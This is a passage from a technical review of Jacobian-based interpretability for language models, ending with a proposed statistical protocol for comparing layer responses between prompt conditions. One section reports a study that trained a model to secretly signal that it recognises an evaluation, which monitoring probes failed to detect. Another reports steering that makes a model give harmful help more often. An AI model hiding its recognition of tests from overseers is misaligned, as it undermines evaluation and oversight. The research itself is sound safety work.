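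An average cosine of −0.2 is large for vectors with 4,096 entries. When Patrawala and colleagues paired contributions from different tokens, the cosines averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. For adjacent layers on the same token, the cosines formed two peaks, near −0.2 and 0.1. The dip between the peaks lies at −0.1, and the researchers counted any cosine below that as a correction. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and began to appear by 21%, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

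To test whether the second layer actually reacts to the first, they scaled the first layer's contribution a inside the second layer's input. Increasing it made the second layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it entirely often made the second layer push in the direction of a instead. The relationship was close to linear, as a Jacobian would predict. If b is the second layer's usual contribution and R its residual Jacobian, adding αa to the input changes the dot product of the two contributions from a · b to about

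a · b + α(a · Ra)

A negative a · Ra therefore means that the layer counteracts part of a change along a.

### Corrected and reinforced directions

Patrawala and colleagues replaced R with its symmetrised version, S = (R + Rᵀ)/2, to find the parts of a that the second layer corrects. This leaves the quantity of interest unchanged, because e · Re equals e · Se for any change e. S also has perpendicular eigenvectors and real eigenvalues. The layer opposes changes along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues and reinforces changes along those with positive eigenvalues.

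Researchers computed S in Llama 3.1 8B for 50 cases with a correction and 50 without. In each case, they plotted the eigenvalues of the 50 eigenvectors along which a had its largest components. With a correction, the eigenvalues formed one peak near −1 and another near 0.5. Without one, they formed a single peak at 0. The researchers concluded that a correcting layer cancels some directions completely and strengthens others, rather than shrinking the whole contribution evenly.

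The two peaks are good evidence against uniform shrinkage, but "cancels completely" is too strong. S ignores any part of the response perpendicular to the change, so its eigenvalues describe what remains along the original direction, not how large the change is after the layer. For example, if R has the rows (−1, 2) and (−2, −1), both eigenvalues of S are −1, which would suggest complete cancellation. But the Jacobian with the skip connection, J = I + R, has the rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), so it turns every change by 90 degrees and doubles its length.

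The ignored antisymmetric part of R, (R − Rᵀ)/2, is probably large in this model. Its squared size and that of S add up to the squared size of R. By the Schur form, the antisymmetric part's squared size is at least half the squared Henrici departure. The departure derived earlier from Fernando and Guitchounts' measurements of Llama was 0.91 to 0.94, so the antisymmetric part makes up at least 41% of R's squared size. Their figures come from mean Jacobians of isolated blocks, so this is only a rough guide to the Jacobians that Patrawala and colleagues used.

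The 50 chosen directions, out of 4,096, carry a little over 15% of the squared length of a, compared with about 10% for the 50 largest components of a random vector. Most of a lies along directions that the plot leaves out.

Depth may also explain part of the difference between the groups. Corrections are most common in the first two-thirds of the layers, so cases without a correction probably come more often from later layers. R tends to be smaller relative to the skip connection in those layers, which would move eigenvalues towards 0 with or without a correction. Patrawala and colleagues don't describe matching the two groups by layer. Comparing tokens with and without a correction at the same layer would control for depth.

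They checked how well the Jacobian predicts the layer's actual response by changing the input by a fraction of *a* and dividing the length of the prediction error by the length of the actual change in output. For changes smaller than a tenth of *a*, the error was consistently around 5% across 46 Jacobians. This test is stricter than checking whether the response grows in proportion to the input change, because it also counts errors in direction.

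The interpretation, however, concerns the whole of a. If the error comes from curvature, it grows roughly in proportion to the size of the step and would reach about 50% for a step as large as a. The scaling experiment suggests that the part of the response along a stays close to linear over that range, but it doesn't test the other directions.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones. They say they haven't tested this. A layer that pulls some coordinates towards a particular value would also oppose a change that overshoots it, and would push in the opposite direction if the change were removed. The peak near 0.5 would need a separate explanation.

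The number of corrections per token also varied with the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averaged 12.4 corrections and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation tended to have more corrections than ordinary English words. Each additional 1,000 tokens of context added about one correction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that tokens whose meaning depends more on context need more correction.

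Some of the evidence about dates is weaker than it appears. "Jul" had exactly 14 corrections in each of its 100 occurrences, and "Today" had exactly 13. Counts would be identical if every document began with the same header, in which case the 100 occurrences amount to one observation. The counts also come from activations, so they show that layers oppose each other more often on some tokens, but not how the Jacobian spectra differ between kinds of text.

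### HalluGuard's substitute for the Jacobian

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, propose a score for detecting hallucinations, in which they include false statements and reasoning errors. In their theory, reasoning errors are small disturbances that grow while a model writes its answer, and the product of the Jacobians from all T steps limits this growth. They assume that the spectral norm of this product is at most e^(βT), so a larger β allows errors to grow faster.

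They call computing these Jacobians for large models intractable and use this score instead:

det(K) + log σ_max − log κ²

K is a matrix built from the neural tangent kernel, which compares the output's derivatives with respect to the weights at different inputs. κ is K's condition number, and σ_max is the largest spectral norm of any J_t. Of the three terms, only σ_max describes the response to changes in the input or state, and the other two concern K. Trained projection layers adjust the kernel's spectrum to make it comparable between models.

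The score detects hallucinated answers well. Zeng and colleagues measured an AUROC of 81.8% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 84.6% on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers match source documents. AUROC is the probability that the score correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of correct and hallucinated answers, and 50% is chance. Using the score to choose between partial answers also raised one model's accuracy on MATH-500 to 81%, about 10 percentage points above ordinary prompting.

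These results don't show that Jacobians differ between correct and incorrect answers. The closest evidence is a table of correlations for three tasks:

| Quantity | SQuAD (reading questions) | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| det(K) | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| log σ_max − log κ² | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The high correlation for mathematics is for a combination of σ_max and κ. If log κ² varies by 5 between answers and log σ_max by only 0.1, the combination will follow κ almost perfectly, regardless of σ_max. Separate correlations for σ_max and κ would show whether both contribute. It is also unclear what the second variable is, because Zeng and colleagues describe the values as correlations between the quantities and "task families".

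The sign of log σ_max doesn't fit the theory either. A larger det(K) lowers the theoretical risk and a larger κ raises it, so a high score should indicate a reliable answer. But a larger σ_max means errors grow faster, and the formula adds log σ_max instead of subtracting it. If the score still works as intended, either the other terms outweigh σ_max or, contrary to the theory, greater amplification is associated with better answers.

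Even an exact σ_max would only crudely measure growth over a whole answer. Multiplying the largest norms doesn't account for whether the directions of successive Jacobians align, and in the Pythia models Farid studied, the product of the blocks' norms far exceeded the true amplification. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of steps, so a long answer could have a higher σ_max without being more sensitive at a typical step.

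Calling a direct test "intractable" also overstates the difficulty. Ten rounds of power iteration take 20 Jacobian products per token, so a 500-token answer takes 10,000. This is too slow for routine detection but feasible for a sample of correct and incorrect answers, provided the test covers the model's continuous computation and not the random choice of tokens.

### Reading evaluation prompts through one lens

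Comparisons of two conditions through the Jacobian lens normally use the same mean Jacobian, J_ℓ, for both, so any difference in the readings must come from the hidden states.

Comparing lens readings between task conditions can miss a difference in Jacobians or suggest one that doesn't exist. Two prompts can have the same hidden state at one token but different earlier tokens, and so different Jacobians from that token to the final layer, yet the lens gives the same reading for both. If the later layers were exactly linear, the Jacobian would be the same for every prompt, but different hidden states would still give different readings.

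Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used the lens to look for signs that a model recognises it is being tested. Such a method is hard to check because nobody knows for certain whether a model has recognised a given prompt as a test. They therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to label its answers by including the symbol § when it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning.

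The model's use of the symbol depended strongly on its instructions. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it used the symbol in 5.0% of answers when the system prompt only identified the model, and in 94.3% when the prompt also included a statement that this was an evaluation. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, it used the symbol in 99.7% of answers without that statement.

They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used the lens to assign probabilities to words about evaluation, words about real use and unrelated control words, and combined these probabilities into 22 scores. They also tested ten linear probes (classifiers that look for one direction in the activations) and a model trained to answer questions about activations. No method predicted the symbol reliably.

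This negative result concerns what the averaged lens can read from the hidden states. The layers' Jacobians could still differ greatly between answers with and without the symbol. Donnelly and colleagues built the lens on the original model so that it would contain no information about the symbol's new meaning. That was a sensible precaution, but training may have changed the later layers, which would make the lens less accurate for them.

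### The assistant persona in 31 languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) compared 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. For each language, they separately averaged the model's activations when it answered in its usual assistant persona and when it played other characters. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which they call the assistant axis.

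The axes for other languages differed considerably from the English axis, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaging 0.743. Similarity tended to be higher for languages with more text on the web. Sampling noise explains little of the gap for Swahili. Two separate English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs had one of 0.886, so if the true English and Swahili axes were identical, their measured similarity should be about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93.

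Yoo and colleagues then used one Jacobian lens to express each axis as a combination of word directions. In 26 languages, the first word chosen was "recommendations" or "policies". They take this as a sign that most of the axes still represent an assistant.

The axes can have low cosines and still produce similar words because the lens amplifies some directions much more than others. Suppose it amplifies one direction tenfold and leaves a perpendicular direction unchanged. Two axes 45 degrees either side of the first direction are perpendicular to each other, but after multiplication by J_ℓ they have a cosine of 0.98. Two axes can therefore share a reading without being alike, and the shared reading doesn't show whether the model's later layers respond to them in the same way in each language.

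Their steering experiment comes closer to measuring a response. In nine languages, they pushed the model away from the assistant persona on harmful requests. Pushing along a language's own axis made the model give harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than pushing along the English axis. This compares two directions within each language, whereas a comparison of Jacobians would apply the same small change in two languages and compare the effects on later layers.

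### Comparisons of the spectra themselves

None of these transformer studies compares the singular spectra of a language model's blocks between two tasks, two instructions, or correct and incorrect answers. The closest evidence on correctness comes from image classifiers, where Novak and colleagues and Storm and colleagues found that high sensitivity is linked to misclassification.

Ostrow and colleagues computed Jacobians of language models on 16 kinds of text but did not report separate results for each kind. Krishna and colleagues reported spectral norms for two groups of puzzles in their small recursive models. The two groups' medians differed by less than 1% in the main model and by about 5% and 8% in the other two. Such small differences in the largest singular value don't rule out a change in what the models respond to, as the motion and colour example shows.

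## How can two conditions be compared soundly?

Suppose a model is given the same two numbers after an instruction to either add or multiply them. The weights are the same in both cases, so any difference between a block's Jacobians must come from the text. That difference may reflect the task, or something else about the prompts, such as their length. The protocol proposed below is meant to separate these explanations. It combines standard linear algebra and statistics, but has not been tested as a whole. Its main precedents compare image models with each other rather than conditions within one model.

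1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and end with the same text.
2. Compute each block's Jacobian at the same token of both prompts, with the rest of the prompt in place.
3. Decompose each Jacobian separately before averaging anything, since a mean Jacobian can have a spectrum unlike any of its members.
4. Compare the logarithms of the singular values within each pair, layer by layer.
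5. Compare the directions that the block amplifies under each condition.
6. Test the differences on new prompts and against baselines.

### Building the pairs

One pair of prompts could begin with "Add the two numbers." and "Multiply the two numbers." and both continue with "Numbers: 47 and 82. Answer:". The final colon is the natural token to measure, because it comes just before the model answers. The instruction has to come before this token, because causal attention prevents later text from affecting an earlier token. The code can be checked by moving the instruction after the measured token, which should make the two Jacobians identical apart from rounding error.

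With only one wording for each instruction, a difference could come from the words "add" and "multiply" themselves. The researcher could instead write 12 matched pairs of wordings, such as "Find the sum" and "Find the product", and give each its own 20 number pairs, for a total of 240 prompt pairs. It's also worth checking that the model adds under one instruction and multiplies under the other.

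The prompts 47 + 82 and 47 × 82 use the same numbers but have different answers, 129 and 3,854, so a difference in the block's Jacobian spectrum might come from the answer the model is about to write rather than the operation. A second set of pairs can match the answers instead of the numbers, such as 5 + 7 and 3 × 4. A difference that appears in both sets is harder to attribute to either the numbers or the answer.

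The researcher should compute J and R for the final colon with respect to its own input. The matrix relating the token "47" to the final colon is also useful, because it would show whether the model uses the number differently under the two instructions.

### Comparing the singular values

Conditions A and B can be compared at each layer and rank k by taking, for each pair, the natural logarithm of the k-th singular value under A minus its logarithm under B, then averaging these differences over pairs. An average of 0.10 means the singular value is typically about 10.5% larger under A. Logarithms are convenient because a doubling in one pair and a halving in another cancel exactly.

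Separating the overall gain from the shape of the spectrum helps when comparing two conditions. For example, singular values of 4 and 2 under one condition and 2 and 1 under the other differ only in gain. Dividing each spectrum by its root-mean-square value removes the difference in gain and leaves any difference in shape.

Weylʼs inequality, which limits how far rounding errors can move a singular value, also applies to two conditions:

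|σₖ(J_A) − σₖ(J_B)| ≤ ‖J_A − J_B‖

where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. If any singular value differs by 0.5, there must be some change of length 1 for which the two responses differ by at least 0.5. But equal singular values put no limit on how much the Jacobians differ.

### Same spectrum, opposite response

Suppose the Jacobian is diag(3, 0.3) under condition A and diag(0.3, 3) under condition B. Both have singular values 3 and 0.3, so they also have the same spectral norm, condition number and effective rank. But the layer amplifies the first coordinate under A and the second under B.

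To detect this, average JᵀJ over the prompts of each condition, as for a root-mean-square spectrum, to get two matrices, G_A and G_B. The mean squared gain along a direction v of length 1 is vᵀGv. The next step is to find the directions for which the gains differ most between conditions, by solving

G_A v = λ G_B v

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, and standard software solves it directly. Each solution v has a ratio λ, the mean squared gain along v under A divided by that under B. In the example, G_A is diag(9, 0.09) and G_B is diag(0.09, 9), so the ratio is 100 for the first coordinate and 0.01 for the second. The typical response under A is therefore ten times as long as under B along the first coordinate, and a tenth as long along the second.

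*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) describes this method for two image models and credits it to Zhou and colleagues. The method finds the small distortions of an image to which the models' relative sensitivities differ most. An earlier method, from *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017), finds the distortions to which a single model is most and least sensitive. Feather and colleagues point out that the earlier method can't distinguish two models that share these distortions, even if their sensitivities to other distortions differ. Comparing only the leading singular vectors of two conditions has the same weakness.

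Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, give a further reason to use G. They prove that G contains exactly the information needed to calculate the average squared response to any random mixture of small changes, provided the mixture doesn't depend on the input. They also show that the ratio between two systems' average squared responses lies between the smallest and largest λ. If every λ is between 0.95 and 1.05, the two systems' average squared responses to any such mixture differ by at most about 5%.

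### Weak directions and regularisation

A ratio can be large because its denominator is tiny. If the mean squared gain along a direction is 10⁻⁶ under A and 10⁻⁸ under B, λ is 100, even though the block almost completely suppresses the direction under both conditions. Rounding error could also produce such a ratio.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani deal with this by adding a small multiple of the identity to each matrix:

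G + ε (trace of G / D) I

The amount added is a fraction ε of the average squared gain. If that average is 1 under both conditions and ε is 0.01, the ratio for the suppressed direction falls from 100 to 1.0001. In the diagonal example, the same ε reduces the ratio from 100 to about 67, and ε = 0.001 reduces it to about 95. Because the ratio depends on ε, a finding should hold for several values of ε. The amount added scales with each matrix's trace, so a uniform change in gain still gives the same ratio in every direction.

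Working with fewer directions also helps. For example, one can compute responses only to the 256 directions along which the residual stream varies most on unrelated text. The statistical tests need the matrices for individual prompts. For 480 prompts and 32 layers, storing every full JᵀJ would take about a terabyte, while the 256 × 256 versions take about 4 GB.

The choice of directions affects the result. In one test, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani used G to match corresponding layers of independently trained image networks. They matched 85.1% of layers correctly with 768 random directions and 93.8% with 768 directions from a principal component analysis, close to the 94.4% from a standard comparison of activations. When they removed the overall gain and compared only the shape of G, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 78.1%, so the gain contains useful information even though it is easy to confound.

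### Ratios, differences and contrastive PCA

Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, developed a similar method for finding patterns in data. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. The contrastive version takes a target dataset and a background dataset, with covariance matrices C_X and C_Y, and finds the direction v of length 1 that maximises

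vᵀC_X v − α vᵀC_Y v

The number α sets how strongly the method penalises variation that also occurs in the background. In one experiment, the target was 5,000 images of handwritten 0s and 1s on photographs of grass, and the background was photographs of grass alone. Ordinary principal component analysis mostly captured variation in the grass, while the contrastive version separated the two digits. Using images of bikes or the sky as the background gave similar results, so the background only needs to share the unwanted variation approximately.

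Replacing the covariance matrices with G_A and G_B compares responses instead of activations. The difference favours directions that the block already amplifies strongly, while the ratio favours those with the largest proportional change. For example, if one direction has mean squared gains of 100 under A and 90 under B, and another has 1 and 0.1, the differences at α = 1 are 10 and 0.9, but the ratios are about 1.1 and 10.

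The two methods give the same leading direction when α equals the largest λ, because the largest eigenvalue of G_A − αG_B is then zero and its eigenvector is the direction with the largest ratio. Abid and colleagues try 40 values of α between 0.1 and 1,000 and keep a few that give clearly different directions, so the user can see how the choice affects the result. They also warn that rescaling every feature to the same variance inflates noisy features that hardly vary. An unregularised ratio similarly inflates directions that hardly respond.

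### How far apart are two sets of directions?

Principal angles measure how far the leading input directions move between conditions. If the columns of V_A and V_B are the k leading directions from conditions A and B, the singular values of V_AᵀV_B are the cosines of the k principal angles. The angles are all 0 degrees if the two sets span the same space and all 90 degrees if the spaces are perpendicular. For unrelated spaces, the squared cosines average k/D, the same chance level as for self-alignment.

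These angles are unreliable when the singular values are close together. Ostrow and colleagues note that an averaged Jacobian keeps its leading directions if the disturbance is small compared with the gaps between singular values, and the same principle applies here. For example, changing both off-diagonal entries of the matrix diag(3, 2.9) from 0 to 0.05 changes the singular values by only about 0.7% but turns the leading direction by 22.5 degrees.

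This rotation has little effect on the response. Under the original matrix, the squared gain along the rotated direction is 99% of the maximum. So alongside the angles, it's useful to report the gain under A along B's k leading directions, as a share of the most that any k directions could capture. This share stays high when two almost equally amplified directions merely swap places.

### What G can't detect

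Like the root-mean-square spectrum, G contains no information about signs or output directions. Averaging JJᵀ instead gives the corresponding matrix for output directions, but neither matrix changes when the response reverses completely, from J to −J.

The difference ΔJ between the two Jacobians of each pair, which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used for "not", also detects a reversal. The leading eigenvectors of the average of ΔJᵀΔJ are the input directions whose responses change most, however they change. The table shows which comparisons detect four simple changes from diag(3, 0.3).

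| Change under condition B | Singular values | JᵀJ | JJᵀ | ΔJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinates exchange gains | same | different | different | different |
| The two output directions change places | same | same | different | different |
| Every response reverses | same | same | same | different |
| Every gain halves | different | different | different | different |

The other comparisons are still worth making alongside the last column. Almost any change to a prompt alters the Jacobian somewhere, so ΔJ will hardly ever be zero. Its size is informative only when compared with the size of ΔJ between two wordings of the same instruction.

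### A longer residual stream

Suppose the measured token's residual stream vector is 20% longer under one condition but points in the same direction. Because RMSNorm divides small changes by the stream's size, all the singular values of the attention part's residual Jacobian fall by 17% (a factor of 1/1.2), even though attention works the same way in both conditions. The same holds for the feed-forward part if its input is 20% longer. The factor is only approximate for the whole block, because attention adds the same output to a longer vector, so the sum points in a slightly different direction than under the other condition.

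Comparing only spectral norms would correctly show that the task makes the block less sensitive to a change of a given size, but it would miss that the cause is the length of the stream and that the task's operation need not have changed.

Multiplying R by the root-mean-square size of the stream, S, corrects for this. If the spectral norm of R is 0.60 with S = 10 and 0.50 with S = 12, the corrected value is 6 in both cases. The corrected matrix describes the response to a change that is a fixed fraction of the stream's size. Reporting both the corrected and uncorrected values shows how much of the difference between conditions is explained by the stream's size.

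The ratios λ provide another check if G is computed from R. If the only change is that the stream is 20% longer under A, then λ = 1/1.44 ≈ 0.69 in every direction. Feather and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a model's relative sensitivity to two distortions, which doesn't change when all of its sensitivities grow by the same factor. Neither check works directly on J, because J includes the identity from the skip connection, which doesn't shrink along with R.

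### Other confounds

Prompt length affects attention. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the last token's attention weight on itself is 1/40 in a 40-token prompt and 1/60 in a 60-token prompt, so the mixing term in its response to its own vector falls by a third. Length also changes the token's position, which the model encodes separately. The simplest solution is to choose wordings with equal token counts, checked with the tokeniser. If that's impossible, a separate experiment can measure the effect of length alone by adding neutral text to one condition, equal in length to the difference between the original prompts.

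Token identity can matter as much as the task, so the measured token and as many tokens before it as possible should be identical in both conditions. A missing space or line break can make the tokeniser split the same final text differently. Patrawala and colleagues found that the number of layers opposing the previous layer varied considerably between tokens, which is a good reason not to compare a colon with a word.

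A few very large activations can change how strongly a layer responds to changes in the others. A vector with 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 300 and the others around 1, has a root-mean-square size of 4.8. If the large coordinate falls to 200 under the other condition, the size drops to 3.3, and RMSNorm passes on changes in the remaining coordinates about 1.46 times as strongly. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found such outlier coordinates in the late-layer activations of 7 of 17 language models, so the problem is common enough to check for. One can list the largest coordinates under each condition and repeat the comparison without the prompts in which they change.

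Rounding error sets a lower limit on the singular values worth comparing. Computing the Jacobian twice for the same prompt, in batches of different sizes, gives a rough estimate of this error. Murphy and Brostow report that 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic give nearly identical results in their comparison of models. However, they used averaged Jacobians and similarities between word directions, so their result is weak evidence about the small singular values of a single Jacobian.

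Difficulty is harder to control. If the model gets 95% of the additions right but only 60% of the multiplications, the Jacobians may differ because the model is less certain about multiplication. One can restrict the comparison to pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly and with similar confidence. But confidence depends partly on the instruction, so this restriction can also remove some of the effect under study. It's safer to report the results with and without the restriction.

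### Which changes count as equally large?

Singular values are ratios of lengths, so they depend on how each coordinate is scaled. If one could stretch some axes of the residual stream and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, the same model would have many possible spectra. Murphy and Brostow prove that RMSNorm rules this out. It places every vector on a sphere, and no later linear layer can compensate for the effect of normalising stretched vectors. Only rotations and a uniform change of scale are still possible, and neither affects a block's singular values.

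This makes the singular values well defined, but two changes of equal length may still differ greatly in how unusual they are for the model. If the stream has a standard deviation of 0.1 along one direction and 2 along another, a change of length 1 is ten standard deviations along the first and half a standard deviation along the second.

To account for this, one can estimate the covariance matrix Σ of the stream on ordinary text and replace J with JΣ^½. The new singular values measure the response to changes of a typical size. In the diagonal example, the standard deviations of 0.1 and 2 turn diag(3, 0.3) into diag(0.3, 0.6), and diag(0.3, 3) into diag(0.03, 6). The two matrices had identical spectra before, but their largest singular values are now 0.6 and 6.

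The ratios λ are still 100 and 0.01. Rescaling the input multiplies G_A and G_B by the same factors, which cancel, so the ratios don't depend on the input coordinates. This is a substantial advantage over comparing spectra. The factors cancel only if both conditions use the same Σ and the regularising identity is absent or added after rescaling. With a separate Σ for each condition, a difference in how much the activations vary would look like a difference in the response.

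Murphy and Brostow found that this scaling matters in practice. They used the Jacobian lens's direction for each word to compare how similarly different models arrange words, on a scale where unrelated arrangements score about 0 and matching ones score 1. Weighting the directions by the natural variation of the hidden states raised the average score in late layers from 0.78 to 0.91. They estimated the covariance of the hidden states from 114,688 token positions, or 28 for each of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. With fewer positions, one can mix the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix, as they do when rescaling word directions.

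The scaling of the output also matters, and the ratios don't cancel it. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tried to identify regions of the mouse visual cortex from how neurons responded to small changes in striped patterns. Treating all neurons' responses equally gave 22% accuracy, against 17% by chance. Accounting for the measured noise raised accuracy to 46%. A language model's forward pass has no comparable noise, so no scaling is obviously correct, but the covariance of the block's output on ordinary text is a reasonable alternative to the raw coordinates.

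### Counting independent observations

A study with 240 pairs, 32 layers and thousands of singular values has millions of numbers but far fewer independent observations. If a researcher measures eight tokens in each prompt and their values have a correlation of 0.5, the eight give about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.1. Averaging the values within each prompt avoids this mistake.

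Prompts that share a wording aren't fully independent. Suppose the difference in log spectral norm has a standard deviation of 0.05 between wordings and 0.2 between prompt pairs with the same wording. With 12 wordings and 20 pairs each, the standard error of the mean difference is about 0.019. Doubling the number of pairs per wording lowers it to 0.017, while doubling the number of wordings lowers it to 0.014. Adding wordings therefore reduces the standard error more than adding pairs to existing wordings, even though the difference varies much more between pairs than between wordings.

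A permutation test needs few assumptions about the distribution of these differences. If the condition has no effect, the labels A and B within a pair are arbitrary. The test swaps the labels at random many times, recalculates the average difference each time, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed one. If the conclusions are meant to apply to the instructions in general, the test should swap the labels together for all 20 pairs that share the same wording.

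The number of wordings limits how small the p-value can be. Ten wordings allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of swaps, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With 12 wordings, it is about 0.0005.

For the ratios λ, each permutation has to repeat the entire calculation, including the search for the best direction, because some direction will appear to differ between the conditions even if none does. With 100 fixed directions and independent errors of 5% in each ratio, the largest ratio is typically about 13% too high, and searching over all combinations of the directions increases this error. Repeating the search with shuffled labels shows how large the best ratio can be by chance.

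### Many layers and new prompts

Testing 32 layers at the 5% level produces 1.6 false positives on average when there is no effect. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one would be 81%. One solution is to record the largest standardised difference across all layers in every permutation, and accept only observed differences that exceed 95% of these maxima. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5% and allows for the similarity between neighbouring layers.

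Fernando and Guitchounts instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in their study of network communities. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/32, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. On average, at most 5% of the accepted results should be false. This is better suited to exploration, where a few mistakes are tolerable. With only ten wordings, however, the smallest possible p-value is 0.002, which is above the first threshold of 0.0016, so a single affected layer could never pass.

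A difference between conditions in layer 20's Jacobian may arise because earlier layers produced a different input, so it doesn't show that the task changes something specific to layer 20. To find out which part of the input matters, one can give the layer the last token's vector from one prompt and the other tokens' vectors from the paired prompt. If the resulting Jacobian resembles that of the first prompt, the difference comes from the last token's state. If it resembles that of the paired prompt, the difference comes from what the last token attends to. These mixed inputs never occur in normal use, so the evidence is only suggestive.

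Like steering vectors, these directions need testing on prompts that weren't used to choose them. The researcher can find the directions with the largest and smallest λ on half the wordings, then measure the gains along those same directions on the other half. If a ratio of 1.5 on the first half falls to 1.02 on the second, most of the apparent difference came from the search.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani applied this kind of test to two groups of image classifiers. They found the directions whose gains differed most between the groups, turned them into small, smooth distortions of images, and tested these on new images and new models. The distortions separated the groups by 1.10 on the study's scale, compared with 0.43 for distortions from a random contrast and 0.03 after shuffling the group labels. Distortions to which both groups were highly sensitive separated them by only 0.31, which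 suggests that the most amplified directions are poorly suited to finding differences between groups.

The chosen distortions also did better than every control in all ten divisions into old and new models. The reported p-value of 0.00098 is 1/1,024, the smallest that ten divisions can give. If the divisions shared models, they weren't independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies, though the gap between 1.10 and 0.43 is still large.

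A direction that passes the test on new prompts shows that the block responds differently under the two conditions. Finding out whether this difference affects the model's answers requires steering with the direction or removing it.

### Baselines

Running the same prompts through a model with random weights shows which differences arise without training. If the spectral norm is smaller under one condition in both the trained and untrained models, the likely causes are prompt length, token identity or the size of the vectors. Most developers don't publish a checkpoint from before training, though OLMo's did, so researchers usually use random weights of the right size instead.

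The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In Murphy and Brostow's comparison of models, the late-layer score was 0.78. When they randomised the blocks and kept the trained output matrix, the score was still 0.57, because the skip connections carry the matrix's structure back through untrained blocks. Training the blocks therefore accounted for only 0.21 of the score. Shuffling the words reduced the score to 0.002, and that baseline alone might suggest that the trained blocks produced nearly all the agreement.

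The other essential baseline comes from pairs of inputs that differ in an irrelevant way, such as two wordings of the same instruction, or the same instruction with a different name or an added neutral sentence. Suppose the spectral norm differs by 6% between addition and multiplication, but by 5% between "Add the two numbers" and "Find the sum". Even if the 6% difference is statistically significant, rewording alone can produce one almost as large.
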